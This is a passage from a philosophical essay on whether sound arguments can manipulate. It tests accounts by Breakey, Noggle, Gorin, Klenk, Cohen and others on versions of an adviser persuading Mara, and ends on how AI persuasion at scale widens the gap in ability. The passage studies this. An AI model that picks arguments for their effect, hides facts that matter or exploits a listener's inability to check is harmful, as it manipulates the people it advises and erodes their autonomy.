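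The defender might say that Green's voters were missing an important fact. They had good reasons to support her popular policies, but a vote for her was also a vote for everything else she would do, and they did not know what mattered most to her. Or the defender might say that Green didn't manipulate anyone, since elections are supposed to make candidates adopt policies that people want. If she had been as open about her climate plans as about her other policies, few people would mind that she had chosen those from a poll.

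In both cases, the manipulation seems to depend on something the listeners did not know. The cases show that someone can manipulate people with accurate arguments, but they do not clearly show that a person can be manipulated into believing what an accurate argument proves.

### Leaving out what might mislead

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses an arguer with no hidden plan of this sort. Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion, and Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks that the facts are true but that Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and defines it by five conditions:

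1. The arguer aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. The arguer believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The arguer knows of some accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The arguer deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting the thesis.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the arguer to do this.

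Anna would not meet the first condition if she had left the facts out only to keep the discussion on topic, because she would not be trying to win Bob over. An arguer may also start with the strongest points and run out of time for the others, but this excuse becomes less plausible in a long discussion or after several short ones. Putting the information in small print, or mentioning it during a conversation about something else, still counts as leaving it out if the purpose is for it to go unnoticed.

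Anna, the arguer, is rational in giving Bob, the listener, true and relevant reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes. Breakey calls this manipulation partly because it fits dictionary definitions of the word. One definition, managing something skilfully, is too broad to help because it also covers good teaching. The other, controlling someone by artful or insidious means, fits better because Anna predicts how Bob would reason and arranges what he knows accordingly, without his noticing.

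Breakey also compares rational manipulation with catchy jingles, perfume and attractive models in advertisements. People who suspect that a jingle has influenced them can pause and think about the product more objectively. Bob can't protect himself this way, because he would be thinking about the facts that Anna chose for him. The case is awkward for the bypassing view because Anna's influence depends on Bob reasoning well with what he has. She engages his reason more fully than any jingle would, which makes him less able to resist her.

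### Why withholding the truth may be wrong

Whether Anna wrongs Bob is a separate question from whether she manipulates him. Breakey argues that she wrongs him, for three reasons related to autonomy.

First, Bob has not consented to what Anna is doing. People who try to persuade us usually present themselves as frank and well informed because this makes them more convincing. We want to judge by everything we would consider relevant, and Anna's method works only as long as Bob doesn't know about it.

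She also fails to respect him as a thinker. She has decided that he would reason badly about the facts, so she does that part of the reasoning for him instead of telling him the facts and explaining why they don't matter. Even if his belief is true, he may drop it when he learns the facts elsewhere. He has also lost the chance to make the mistake and learn from it. If he finds out what Anna did, he will probably trust her less, even when she is right.

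The third reason is that Bob is entitled to run his own life. Breakey argues that even people who demonstrably reason better have no right to rule someone else's thoughts or actions, because the proper role of each person's reason is to govern that person's own life. If this is right, the adviser's superior ability gives the adviser no authority over how Mara lives.

Anna may also be mistaken. People tend to overrate their own rationality, and because she hides the facts from Bob, he can't use them to correct her.

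One objection is that Bob could have looked up the facts himself. Breakey replies that Bob had no reason to think he was hearing only one side, and that lying is wrong even when the victim could have checked. Another objection is that true beliefs matter, sometimes a great deal. Breakey accepts that this might justify rational manipulation in rare emergencies, but says that good consequences do not ordinarily justify overriding people's autonomy.

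The philosopher Stephen John gives scientists more freedom than this. He thinks laypeople have a false picture of how science works, so they lose confidence in sound results when they see the normal mess behind them, as many did when climate scientists' emails became public. He concludes that it is sometimes acceptable for scientists to hide that mess to help people reach well-established beliefs. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as instruments. McKenna objects on practical grounds that, by John's own account, people reject science largely because they suspect scientists of serving their own interests, and that hiding things would partly justify this suspicion. McKenna allows that John may be right about climate change, where the stakes are very high, but not about science in general.

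### When listeners should expect omissions

Leaving out relevant facts is often not manipulation, because the listener should expect it. Courts tell jurors that rules keep some evidence from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Salespeople and politicians have the recognised job of arguing for one side. In an open quarrel, neither side expects the other to volunteer facts that would hurt its own case. A science teacher's pupils can't reasonably expect to hear the case for a conspiracy theory. Breakey thinks listeners in all these situations know, or should know, that they need to look elsewhere for the rest.

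Other situations are less clear. A doctor who recommends a treatment might reasonably stick to the medical facts, but doctors also need informed consent, so a patient may expect to hear anything they would find relevant. Someone whose best friend sells cars may expect the friend to be franker than other salespeople. In such cases, the arguer may assume that the listener knows the rules when the listener has different rules in mind.

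It is possible to manipulate someone without wronging them. Teachers often leave out true information because it would confuse young children, who may not expect this. Breakey says this can, strictly speaking, be rational manipulation, but it is not wrong, since children have a weaker claim to autonomy and good teaching eventually enables them to judge the teacher's choices. Gorin also thinks manipulation can be harmless. He sees nothing wrong in his case of the doctor who uses a framing trick on a severely depressed patient, because the patient is not responding properly to reasons and the trick leads to a choice the patient has good reason to make.

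Breakey also imagines a listener who cannot tell science from pseudoscience. The listener wrongly suspects scientists of manipulating him because they never mention things he considers obviously relevant. Mara may be in the reverse position in version C. The adviser may well be manipulating her, but she has no reason to suspect it because she doesn't notice that anything is missing.

### Other wrongs that leave the reasons intact

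Mitchell and Douglas ask in *Wrongful rational persuasion online* whether rational persuasion can be wrong, without relying on any theory of manipulation. They set four strict conditions for rational persuasion so that nobody can dismiss their examples as something else. The conditions require the persuader to give only reasons and the listener to change their mind because of them. A reason here is a fact that actually counts in favour of the attitude the persuader wants the listener to adopt. The persuader must state it explicitly, which rules out subliminal images and even hints. Threats and bribes don't qualify either, because they create a new incentive to adopt the attitude.

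Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that philosophers have used to explain why coercion, deception, manipulation and similar kinds of influence are wrong. An influence may interfere with a person's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than a moral or rational equal, harm them, or come from someone who lacks the standing to influence them in that way. They assume that each feature makes an influence wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh it. They argue that rational persuasion can have any of these features, and give three kinds of example.

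One disputed case is tailoring a message to an audience. Mills described a politician who talks about jobs in a neighbourhood hit hard by recession, but doesn't tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support, but not about his plan to cut government funding for AIDS research, which he mentions only at a rally of people worried about the deficit. Mills thought this was acceptable, since no speech can cover everything and it makes sense to focus on what the audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician chooses topics by what will win votes. The lobbying group may care about medical research as much as gay rights, and its members may assume from his silence that he has nothing important to say about it, so he misleads them and arguably uses them as tools for getting elected.

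Someone can also **persuade without standing**. Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, hears about this and, unasked, gives her some very good reasons for one of the options. Alice doesn't know her well enough for this to be her business. It may also be too early, because Bertha has not had a chance to think, or too late, because she has already decided and Alice will only make her doubt herself. But Alice does not seem to manipulate her. She says what she believes, hides nothing and has no further aim, so if she does wrong, it is for some other reason.

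Their third example is **using truths to establish a falsehood**. Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but for her own reasons she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the sign in the window says so, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles concludes that the shop is open. Daphne has deceived Charles without lying, and many people would say she has also manipulated him.

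Daphne could not have done this with a sound argument that the shop is open, because the conclusion of a sound argument is true. Her facts make it likely that the shop is open, but they don't guarantee it. She could give Charles a sound argument that the shop is *normally* open at this time and leave him to infer that it is open now. Anyone who wants to mislead people with a sound argument has to rely on them to draw a further conclusion that the argument doesn't prove.

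Marin agrees that these kinds of persuasion can be harmful, but would also ask whether the listener has the standing to judge the argument. Someone who can't judge between two sets of studies about cholesterol perhaps shouldn't decide the matter by argument, and would do better to ask a doctor. On this view, the harm comes partly from an environment that encourages people to trust their own reasoning on subjects where it isn't enough. This partly fits Mara, because the adviser invites her to judge something she can't, but it would be strange to tell her that she lacks the standing to decide how to live.

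### Persuasion as paternalism

Giving someone good reasons can also be insulting. Tsai argues that rational persuasion may be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. In Tsai's main example, Peter presses his daughter Claire to choose law school over philosophy. He doubts that she will consider everything she ought to, so he presents her with income statistics, job prospects and testimonials a month before she has to decide. He makes his preference plain and is not open to changing his mind.

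According to Galley, Tsai gives three conditions that are together sufficient for paternalism: the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh the evidence, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on their deliberation in a way that keeps them from engaging with the reasons independently. In the law school example, even if Peter is right, he makes it harder for the decision to be fully Claire's.

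McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic condition and whose doctor is enthusiastic about a device to treat it. The doctor explains its benefits at length, but can't say much about its cost or inconvenience, or whether it would suit Craig's way of life. Since the doctor also controls which treatments Craig can have, his arguments put pressure on Craig that doesn't depend on their merits. McKenna thinks that, however good these arguments are, the doctor fails to respect Craig's autonomy, just as Peter fails to respect Claire's.

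Critics have replied that such examples show a fault in the persuader rather than in rational persuasion. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, argues that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion, and that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with people's inquiries to improve what they know or believe. Galley argues that all three of Tsai's conditions can be met to different degrees. Anyone who tries to persuade someone must think that person has missed something, so some distrust is unavoidable. Peter would have done nothing wrong if he had thought Claire might have missed one useful article, offered it tentatively, and listened to her case for philosophy.

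These replies are fair, but they don't show that giving good reasons is always respectful. Peter could meet all of Mitchell and Douglas's conditions and still fall well short of Bondy's ideal, and many people do. Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts Tsai's main claim but thinks objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, it would presumably matter a great deal whether Claire had asked her father for his opinion.

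Whoever is right, Peter's fault does not seem to be manipulation. He tells Claire exactly what he wants and why, so she can discount his enthusiasm. The same arguments would be manipulative if he had posed as a neutral adviser and left out the figures that favoured philosophy. McKenna similarly says that a philosopher who gives a slanted summary of a debate while claiming only to set out the facts may be engaging in rational persuasion, but is clearly being manipulative.

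### The missing brother

Version C meets Breakey's conditions if the adviser sincerely believes that Mara should stop putting her family and neighbours first, but withholds the fact that her brother has come to depend on her because she might wrongly take it as a reason not to change. Mara's expectations are innocent enough, since she is dealing with an adviser and not an opposing lawyer.

The thesis has to be that Mara *should* give up the priority, all things considered. The adviser's sound argument proves only that she has a strong reason to give it up, and her brother's dependence is no evidence against that. As with Charles and the shop, Mara takes the last step to the thesis herself, and the omission of her brother's dependence affects only that step. So the adviser can still manipulate her with a perfectly accurate argument.

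If the adviser privately thinks the needs of Mara's brother should outweigh the argument, the adviser no longer believes the thesis, so Breakey's second condition fails. Version C is then much closer to what Daphne does to Charles. If the adviser forgot about the brother, nobody has manipulated Mara, though she still lacks the same consideration. Lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving him out, since an adviser who wrote 200 steps could have mentioned him.

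The argument's length makes the omission harder to notice. If the adviser had just said that Mara's time and money would do more good for strangers, she would probably have thought at once of the people who would lose them. Instead, she spends the weekend on the steps she was given. A long argument also looks thorough, so if she does wonder about her family, she may assume the answer is somewhere in the 140 steps she did not read closely. Even if she later learns how much her brother needs her, she can't easily tell whether the adviser hid this from her, thought it irrelevant, or believed that a general point about dependants at step 90 had already dealt with it.

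The adviser would have to do more than mention Mara's brother somewhere. A sentence about him at step 163, between two steps that each take an hour to understand, could be as easy to miss as small print. The adviser could also mention him prominently and add 40 steps to show that his dependence on her doesn't outweigh the reason to change. Mara could not check those steps either, but she would be better off because she would know that her brother needed her, and could call him and decide for herself how much that mattered.

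### Choosing the argument that works

The adviser in version B may leave out nothing relevant, in which case Breakey's definition does not apply. The adviser also need not be preparing a later lie, as happens in Trust Me. Of Mitchell and Douglas's five features, disrespect is the most likely to be present, since the adviser treats Mara as something to move and would have been just as happy to use a bad argument. That disrespect may make the adviser's conduct wrong without making it manipulative.

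If the argument were short and someone told Mara how the adviser had chosen it, she could reasonably reply that she had checked it, and that a sound argument is sound no matter who chose it or why. She cannot say this about an argument with 200 steps, so she is probably relying, at least partly, on the assumption that the adviser gave it to her because it was good.

That assumption is false in version B, and it affects how likely the argument is to be sound. Suppose the adviser has 100 possible arguments, of which 20 are sound, and picks at random from those that would convince Mara. If all 100 would convince her, the chosen argument has a 20 per cent chance of being sound. If she could spot nine in ten of the unsound arguments and always accepted the sound ones, only eight unsound arguments would convince her, and the chance would rise to 20 in 28, or about 71 per cent. An honest adviser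 who could tell which arguments were sound would discard the 80 unsound ones before considering what would convince her.

So Gorin's claim that a good reason can be the more effective way to influence someone depends largely on the listener. Even a cynical adviser has a motive to use good arguments with people who can tell them from bad ones. The adviser has hardly any such motive with Mara, and she gets one of the 20 mostly by luck.

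This lets a defender of the bypassing view count version B as manipulation. Under the wide definition, the adviser seemed not to subvert Mara's reason, because a sound argument guided her towards a reason she really had. But if her trust in the adviser partly guided her, she was lucky in the same way as the listener in Trust Me, whose misplaced trust happened to do no harm. The defender can then say that the adviser manipulated her by exploiting that trust, as long as the adviser knew she was relying on it and let her continue.

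Mara would have trouble finding any of this out. Voters who heard the politician's different speeches could compare them and discover what he had left out of each, but the adviser wrote this argument only for her. An argument chosen because it is sound can be identical to one chosen because it will persuade her. She could ask the adviser why this one was chosen, but an adviser who chooses arguments to persuade her might choose the answer for the same reason.

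## What do accounts of manipulation that do not rest on bypassing say?

A philosopher can hold that the adviser manipulates Mara without claiming that the adviser bypassed any part of her reason. On some accounts, manipulation depends on whether the manipulator is trying to make the other person go wrong, and on others it depends on whether the manipulator cares about giving that person reasons. These accounts mostly imply that the honest adviser in version A does not manipulate Mara and that the adviser who planted the flaw in version D does. They differ on version B, where the adviser chose a sound argument only because it would work, and on version C, where the adviser left out Mara's brother.

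### Leading someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* begins with examples of manipulation that use very different techniques. A swindler poses as a police officer to get at someone's savings, Satan reminds a fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, and an adult sulks until a friend gives in. Noggle thinks all these manipulators are trying to lead someone astray. Ideally, our beliefs are true and we attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand, our desires fit what we think we have most reason to do, and our emotions suit the situation. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's "psychological levers" away from these ideal settings. Philosophers often call this a trickery account.

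One attraction of the account is that the same technique can be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. If I describe starving children to you in vivid detail because I think you care too little about them, I am trying to improve your response. If I do it to distract you from something more important, I am manipulating you. The account also applies easily to the graphic warnings about smoking that caused trouble for the bypassing view. Those are manipulative only if the people who print them think the warnings will make smokers more frightened than they should be.

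Noggle considers defining the ideal settings by objective standards or by the target's own, but chooses the influencer's. Lying similarly depends on what the speaker believes, since people who say what they think is false are lying even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also wants people to be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively, because otherwise forbidding manipulation would make little sense. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) calls Noggle's account the most significant of this "influencer-centered" kind.

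In version A, the adviser does not manipulate Mara, because the adviser wants her to believe something the adviser thinks is true and relevant. In version D, the adviser manipulates her if they planted the flaw but not if they missed it, just as someone who sincerely says the earth is flat is not lying.

Whether version C is manipulation on Noggle's account depends on whether the adviser thinks the brother's dependence on Mara is relevant. Noggle's ideal is to attend to all the relevant truths, so deliberately leaving one out can be manipulative, as when a charity does not mention how much of each donation goes on its administrators' salaries. An adviser who thinks the brother's dependence matters and hides it is manipulating Mara. But an adviser who sincerely thinks it is irrelevant and would only confuse her is moving her closer to the ideal as the adviser sees it. The same may be true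 of Breakey's Anna, who hides facts from Bob because she thinks they would mislead him. If so, what Breakey calls rational manipulation is not manipulation on Noggle's account.

In version B, an adviser who privately thinks the argument is bad manipulates Mara even though it is sound, like a liar who accidentally tells the truth. An adviser who thinks it is good does not manipulate her, however cynical the reason for choosing it. An adviser who has never considered whether it is good fits one of Noggle's descriptions of deception, asserting something you do not believe in order to make someone else believe it, but does not fit another, trying to get someone to believe what you take to be false. The difference between the descriptions hardly matters for Iago, who knows his evidence is worthless, but in version B it determines whether an adviser with no opinion manipulates Mara.

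### By whose standards?

Noggle judges manipulators by their own standards, so on his account a racist who stirs up racial fear and sincerely thinks the fear is justified is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist. Gillian Brock suggested another counterexample, a sincere advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle replies that the advertiser's sincerity makes the influence non-manipulative, though it may still be wrong.

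Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. By this standard, the racist's sincerity does not excuse him. The adviser in version B probably does not manipulate Mara, because a sound argument is not obviously a non-rational means and does not seem to make her deliberation worse. The verdict on version C depends on whether her brother's needs really bear on her decision, whatever the adviser thinks, and on whether leaving something out is a non-rational means of influence.

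An objective standard has trouble with honest mistakes. An adviser who overlooked the flaw in version D intended to use the argument, but did not intend to use a bad one. If intending to use the argument is enough for manipulation, a teacher who passes on a fallacious proof in good faith is a manipulator. If the adviser must also know that the argument is bad, then the standard depends on what the adviser believes.

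Anne Barnhill's definition is close to Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. The manipulator makes someone fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in that person's interest. This would help explain why people hesitate to call a well-meant trick manipulation, but it fits Mara's case awkwardly, because the argument is about what she owes to other people. If the planted flaw persuades her to stop paying her brother's rent, and her life becomes easier, it may not count as manipulation. It would count if the same flaw had persuaded her to give her savings to strangers. Barnhill also suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the manipulator's standards and sometimes by objective ones. If so, neither Noggle's account nor Hanna's can match every use of the word.

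### From trickery to mistakes

Trickery accounts also don't easily explain manipulation by pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Carola need not believe anything false, and her alarm may be appropriate, but most people would say that Mark manipulates her.

Noggle (2026), in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, returns to a broader theory from a book published the year before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, as before, or akrasia, which means acting against one's better judgement. A parent who gives in to nagging for ice cream has no false belief about it, but does what they had decided not to do. Shlomo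 Cohen doubts that all manipulative pressure works like this, and Carola's case supports the doubt, because eating a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself looks like a sensible decision.

Mara does not act against her better judgement, so on this account the adviser can manipulate her only by inducing some other mistake. In version D, she wrongly believes that step 141 follows. In version C, she overlooks her brother, which is a mistake if he matters. Version B is harder, because she has drawn a true conclusion from a sound argument. But she may have accepted the argument partly because she wrongly trusted that the adviser had picked it for its quality. The adviser can then count as manipulative if the account covers mistakes about why someone is offering an argument, and not only about its conclusion. In version A, Mara may wrongly think she has understood the argument, but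 the adviser told her she could not check it and does not rely on her forgetting this.

### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin's cases of manipulation by sound argument count against bypassing. His own account does not require the target to go wrong. In a 2018 chapter that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he suggests that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it would have been different had the reasons been different. For example, if a forecaster announces sunshine every day, the forecasts don't track the weather, even though they are right on sunny days.

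The adviser in version B is like this forecaster. The argument happens to be sound, but the adviser would have used an unsound one if it had worked better, so the adviser manipulates Mara. The adviser in version A would have withheld an argument that seemed unsound. Unlike an adviser who misses a flaw, one who plants a flaw deliberately ignores whether the argument gives Mara a reason.

In Version C, whether the advice tracks Mara's reasons depends on why the adviser left out the brother. If the adviser did so because mentioning him might have changed her mind, the advice would have been the same however badly the brother needed her, so it does not track her reasons. But if the adviser thought hard about the brother and concluded that the strangers' claims were stronger, the advice does track her reasons, even though she knows nothing about that thinking.

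Klenk objects to the similar idea that manipulators are people who don't care whether the change they want is reasonable for the other person. A marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past it, and this doesn't seem manipulative. Gorin could reply that the poster still tracks reasons as long as the marketer would change it if the benefits turned out not to be real.

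A more general difficulty is that "reasons" can mean several things. A person's reasons may be whatever actually counts in favour of an action, or what would count in favour of it if their beliefs were true. The two can differ, as Gorin's wide and narrow definitions of subversion did when the flaw in version D was a false premise that Mara already believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that accounts of this sort are hard to evaluate until their defenders choose between such meanings.

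Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that they respond badly. They may fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that this bypasses anything, because the manipulator needs the other person to deliberate and makes that deliberation serve the manipulator's ends. Renzo connects this with Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means, because the manipulator uses the very ability that makes someone an agent. This can happen even when the manipulator is trying to help. If I trick you into reaching a goal you chose, I still don't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

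Suppose, in a variant of version D, that Mara does have a strong reason to give up the priority, but the adviser cannot find a good argument for it and so invents a bad one. Mara then does something she has reason to do, but she does it because of a step that gives her no reason. Renzo can still say that the adviser manipulated her, because she did the right thing for the wrong reason.

Version B is harder for Renzo than for Gorin. Mara acted for a good reason if she changed her life because she followed the main steps, but not if the fluent writing persuaded her. But an adviser who wants her agreement and doesn't mind how it comes about has not clearly tried to make her respond badly. Renzo would need to say that the adviser intended the prose to persuade her in place of the reasons. In version C, the intention is clear if the adviser hid the brother so that Mara would not respond to his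 needs, but less clear if the adviser thought hearing about him would make her decide badly.

### Careless influence

Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. On Klenk's definition, you aim to manipulate someone if and only if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something by some method, and you disregard whether that method reveals to them whatever reasons they may have to do so. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes as talk by someone who does not care whether it is true.

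For Klenk, influence can be manipulative even when the influencer cares that the other person has good reasons to comply. A parent may know that a toddler has an excellent reason to wear a coat and still use whatever method gets the coat on. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but does not think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that parents of young children are often entitled to use it.

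Klenk's account can explain a case that is difficult for trickery accounts. A politician sees that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, without caring about the environment at all. The voters reason well and may reach a true conclusion. A defender of the trickery account could say that the voters break a rule against acting on insincere influences. Klenk answers that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated. A simpler explanation is that the politician would have used any method that won votes. Version B is much the same case with a single listener, so Klenk should conclude that the adviser acts manipulatively.

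*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a separate account of what it is to *be* manipulated. Someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and a careless influence can be such an injustice. The resulting belief may still be true. Even if Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could have complained about how Iago led him to believe it. Mara could make the same complaint in version B. If the adviser had made an honest mistake in version D, Mara would have a false belief about the argument but probably no injustice to complain of.

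Klenk's definition gives a surprising result for Version C, because it mentions only reasons *for* doing what the manipulator wants. An adviser might take great care to help Mara see the reason for giving up the priority, and equal care to hide the reason against. Taken literally, the definition does not count that adviser as careless. Klenk also says, more broadly, that manipulators do not care whether their method helps someone assess their situation adequately. This wording covers the brother and seems better, since hiding the reasons on one side is a very common way to manipulate people.

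### Is it careless to give Mara an argument she cannot assess?

The adviser in version A knows that Mara cannot check the argument and gives it to her anyway. This seems to fit Klenk's description of a typical manipulator as someone who would have chosen the method even if it did not reveal the other person's reasons. The argument is sound, but that does not mean it reveals Mara's reasons to her. A proof in Hungarian may be as sound as its English translation, but it reveals nothing to someone who reads only English.

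How well the description fits depends on what counts as revealing a reason. For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it helps someone do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. A method can help by making this more likely. On this view, an argument can partly reveal a reason. After following 60 steps closely, Mara may partly understand why strangers have a claim on her, and understand it better than if the adviser had simply told her that they do. An adviser who gives her the argument to help her understand this is not careless.

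The adviser could also say that the argument comes with a different reason to believe the conclusion. By telling Mara that they believe the argument and that she cannot check it, the adviser openly asks her to consider how far to trust them. If the adviser is reliable, their belief is a reason to believe the conclusion. But the adviser could have given her that reason in one sentence. If the 200 steps are there only to make that sentence more impressive, they are a careless way to influence her.

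Two advisers might give Mara the same text and the same warning for different reasons. One chose the argument because it showed the reason most clearly, and warned her so that she would not trust it too much. The other added the warning because people find candid warnings disarming. Only the second adviser is careless, and that case is version B with a warning attached.

Klenk also offers a stricter test, under which influence is manipulative unless the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the method would in fact reveal them. Klenk adds the second condition because of an imagined case in which Mr Spock is influenced only through written proofs. These always reveal reasons to him, so nobody could fail the first condition, but Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate him. The second condition does not seem to help, since proofs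 that always reveal reasons meet it too. It also seems to count innocent people as manipulators, such as a mathematics teacher whose proof none of the students understand, and perhaps the honest adviser. The simpler definition avoids this because it depends on what the influencer disregards, not on whether the explanation succeeds.

In another of Klenk's examples, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. There is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but because of whom Bart trusts, he can take in only the evidence for Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the Democratic Party's symbol. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation, which is odd, because Kelly seems to choose this appeal without regard for whether it reveals the evidence. The adviser in version A at least gives Mara the real argument and tells her what she cannot do with it.

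### Operating a person

Noggle describes manipulation using the image of psychological levers, and Mills uses the image of causal levers. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Cohen treats this kind of image as essential to the concept. In Cohen's account, we see an influence as manipulation when we see it as operating a person like a mechanism, which Cohen calls "mechanification". Cohen does not think that necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. On this view, influences resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins.

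The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make influencing a person more like operating them. The influencer may intend to operate the person, get into their head, exploit their psychological vulnerabilities or not be open about what is going on. The influence may also have effects the person does not want, or differ from what people would expect in the situation. No single feature is essential, which would explain why philosophers keep finding counterexamples to one another's definitions.

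An adviser who knows which steps Mara cannot judge can predict what she will accept without asking whether it is true, even though a person who spends a weekend thinking does not seem much like a machine. In version B, the adviser works out what will move her without telling her, and behaves in a way people do not expect of advisers. Version C adds a hidden fact and probably a result she would not want, and version D exploits her inability to see the flaw. Version A has hardly any of these features.

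This ordering seems right, but the account has no rule for weighing the features, so two people could agree on every fact about version B and still disagree about whether to call it manipulation. The label would not settle much, because Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Manipulation also includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. Noggle thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announce a debate between Cohen and Noggle, with commentaries by four other authors planned for March 2027.

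Accounts based on pressure barely apply to Mara's case. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Mara may feel that she has to accept what she cannot refute, but the adviser attaches no unpleasant consequence to refusing. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation, so the absence of pressure does not show that the adviser isn't manipulating her.

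### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the adviser in version B has no opinion about whether the argument is sound, and that the adviser in version D planted the flaw.

| Account | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Unclear | Yes, if the adviser thinks the brother matters | Yes |
| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | No | Probably not | Only if it is likely to be bad for Mara | Only if it is likely to be bad for Mara |
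| Objectively worse deliberation (Hanna) | No | Probably not | Yes, if the brother really matters and omission is a non-rational means | Yes |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | No | Yes, if it works through her mistaken trust | Yes, if overlooking the brother is a mistake | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | No | Yes | Yes, unless the adviser weighed the brother fairly | Yes |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | No | Only if the adviser means the wrong thing to persuade her | Yes, if the adviser meant to stop her responding to his needs | Yes |
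| Carelessness (Klenk) | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the wording | Yes |
| Cluster (Cohen) | Hardly | To some degree | To some degree | Clearly |
| Pressure | No pressure | No pressure | No pressure | No pressure |

In version D, both the argument and the adviser's motives are bad, so most accounts give some reason to object. In version B, the argument is good but the motives are bad. Gorin and Klenk condemn the adviser for how the adviser chose the argument. Hanna looks at how the argument affects Mara's deliberation, and it seems to do no harm. In version C, the argument is again good, but Mara may have needed something else. The accounts differ over whether this depends on the adviser's opinion of the brother, the facts about the brother, or what Mara would have wanted to know.

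Version A seems not to be manipulation, because the accounts mostly judge the adviser and the argument, and both are good. That verdict is open to dispute if Mara must also respond to the reasons herself. On Gorin's account, the influence tracks reasons only because the adviser rejects bad arguments. Mara accepts whatever is left, so the process as a whole responds to reasons although her part of it hardly does. On Renzo's account, she may do the right thing for the wrong reason, which is that the adviser sounded sure. The adviser may foresee this without intending it, and so far only the lack of intention keeps version A from being manipulation.

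According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that manipulation does not require full intention. She thinks it can be enough to aim at getting someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. The honest adviser wants Mara to change her life, and knows that she will probably be convinced by steps she cannot assess. Whether that is reckless depends on how much trouble the adviser should have taken. A single warning may be enough for an argument about which phone to buy, but if the argument will change how Mara treats her family, the adviser could at least have tried to make it shorter.

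## Does a large gap in ability make argument manipulative?

On most accounts of manipulation, the adviser in version A does not manipulate Mara, because they give her a sound argument and warn her that she cannot check it. But the adviser argues so much better than Mara that they could probably have convinced her of the opposite. Some people will feel that it is always unfair to argue with someone you could talk into almost anything.

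### What the adviser can do and Mara cannot

The adviser can build a convincing case for many different conclusions, for example that Mara should stop putting her family first, that she should put them even further ahead of strangers, or that she should move to Lisbon.

The adviser can also predict which of these cases she will accept. An arguer can learn to do this by practising on other people. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how AI might come to change people's minds, roughly estimates that 100 million dollars, at 20 dollars an hour, would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI. People could report their opinions after each one. A human arguer talking day and night would need about 570 years to have that many conversations.

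Finally, the adviser can answer whatever Mara says in reply. When she argues with a friend of about her own ability, the friend can usually answer her bad objections but often gets stuck on the good ones. Suppose half her objections are good, and the friend can convincingly answer 90 per cent of the bad ones and 30 per cent of the good ones. An objection that the friend answers convincingly then has a 75 per cent chance of being bad. But if the adviser can convincingly answer 99 per cent of both kinds, that chance stays at 50 per cent, and Mara learns nothing from a convincing answer about whether her objection was good.

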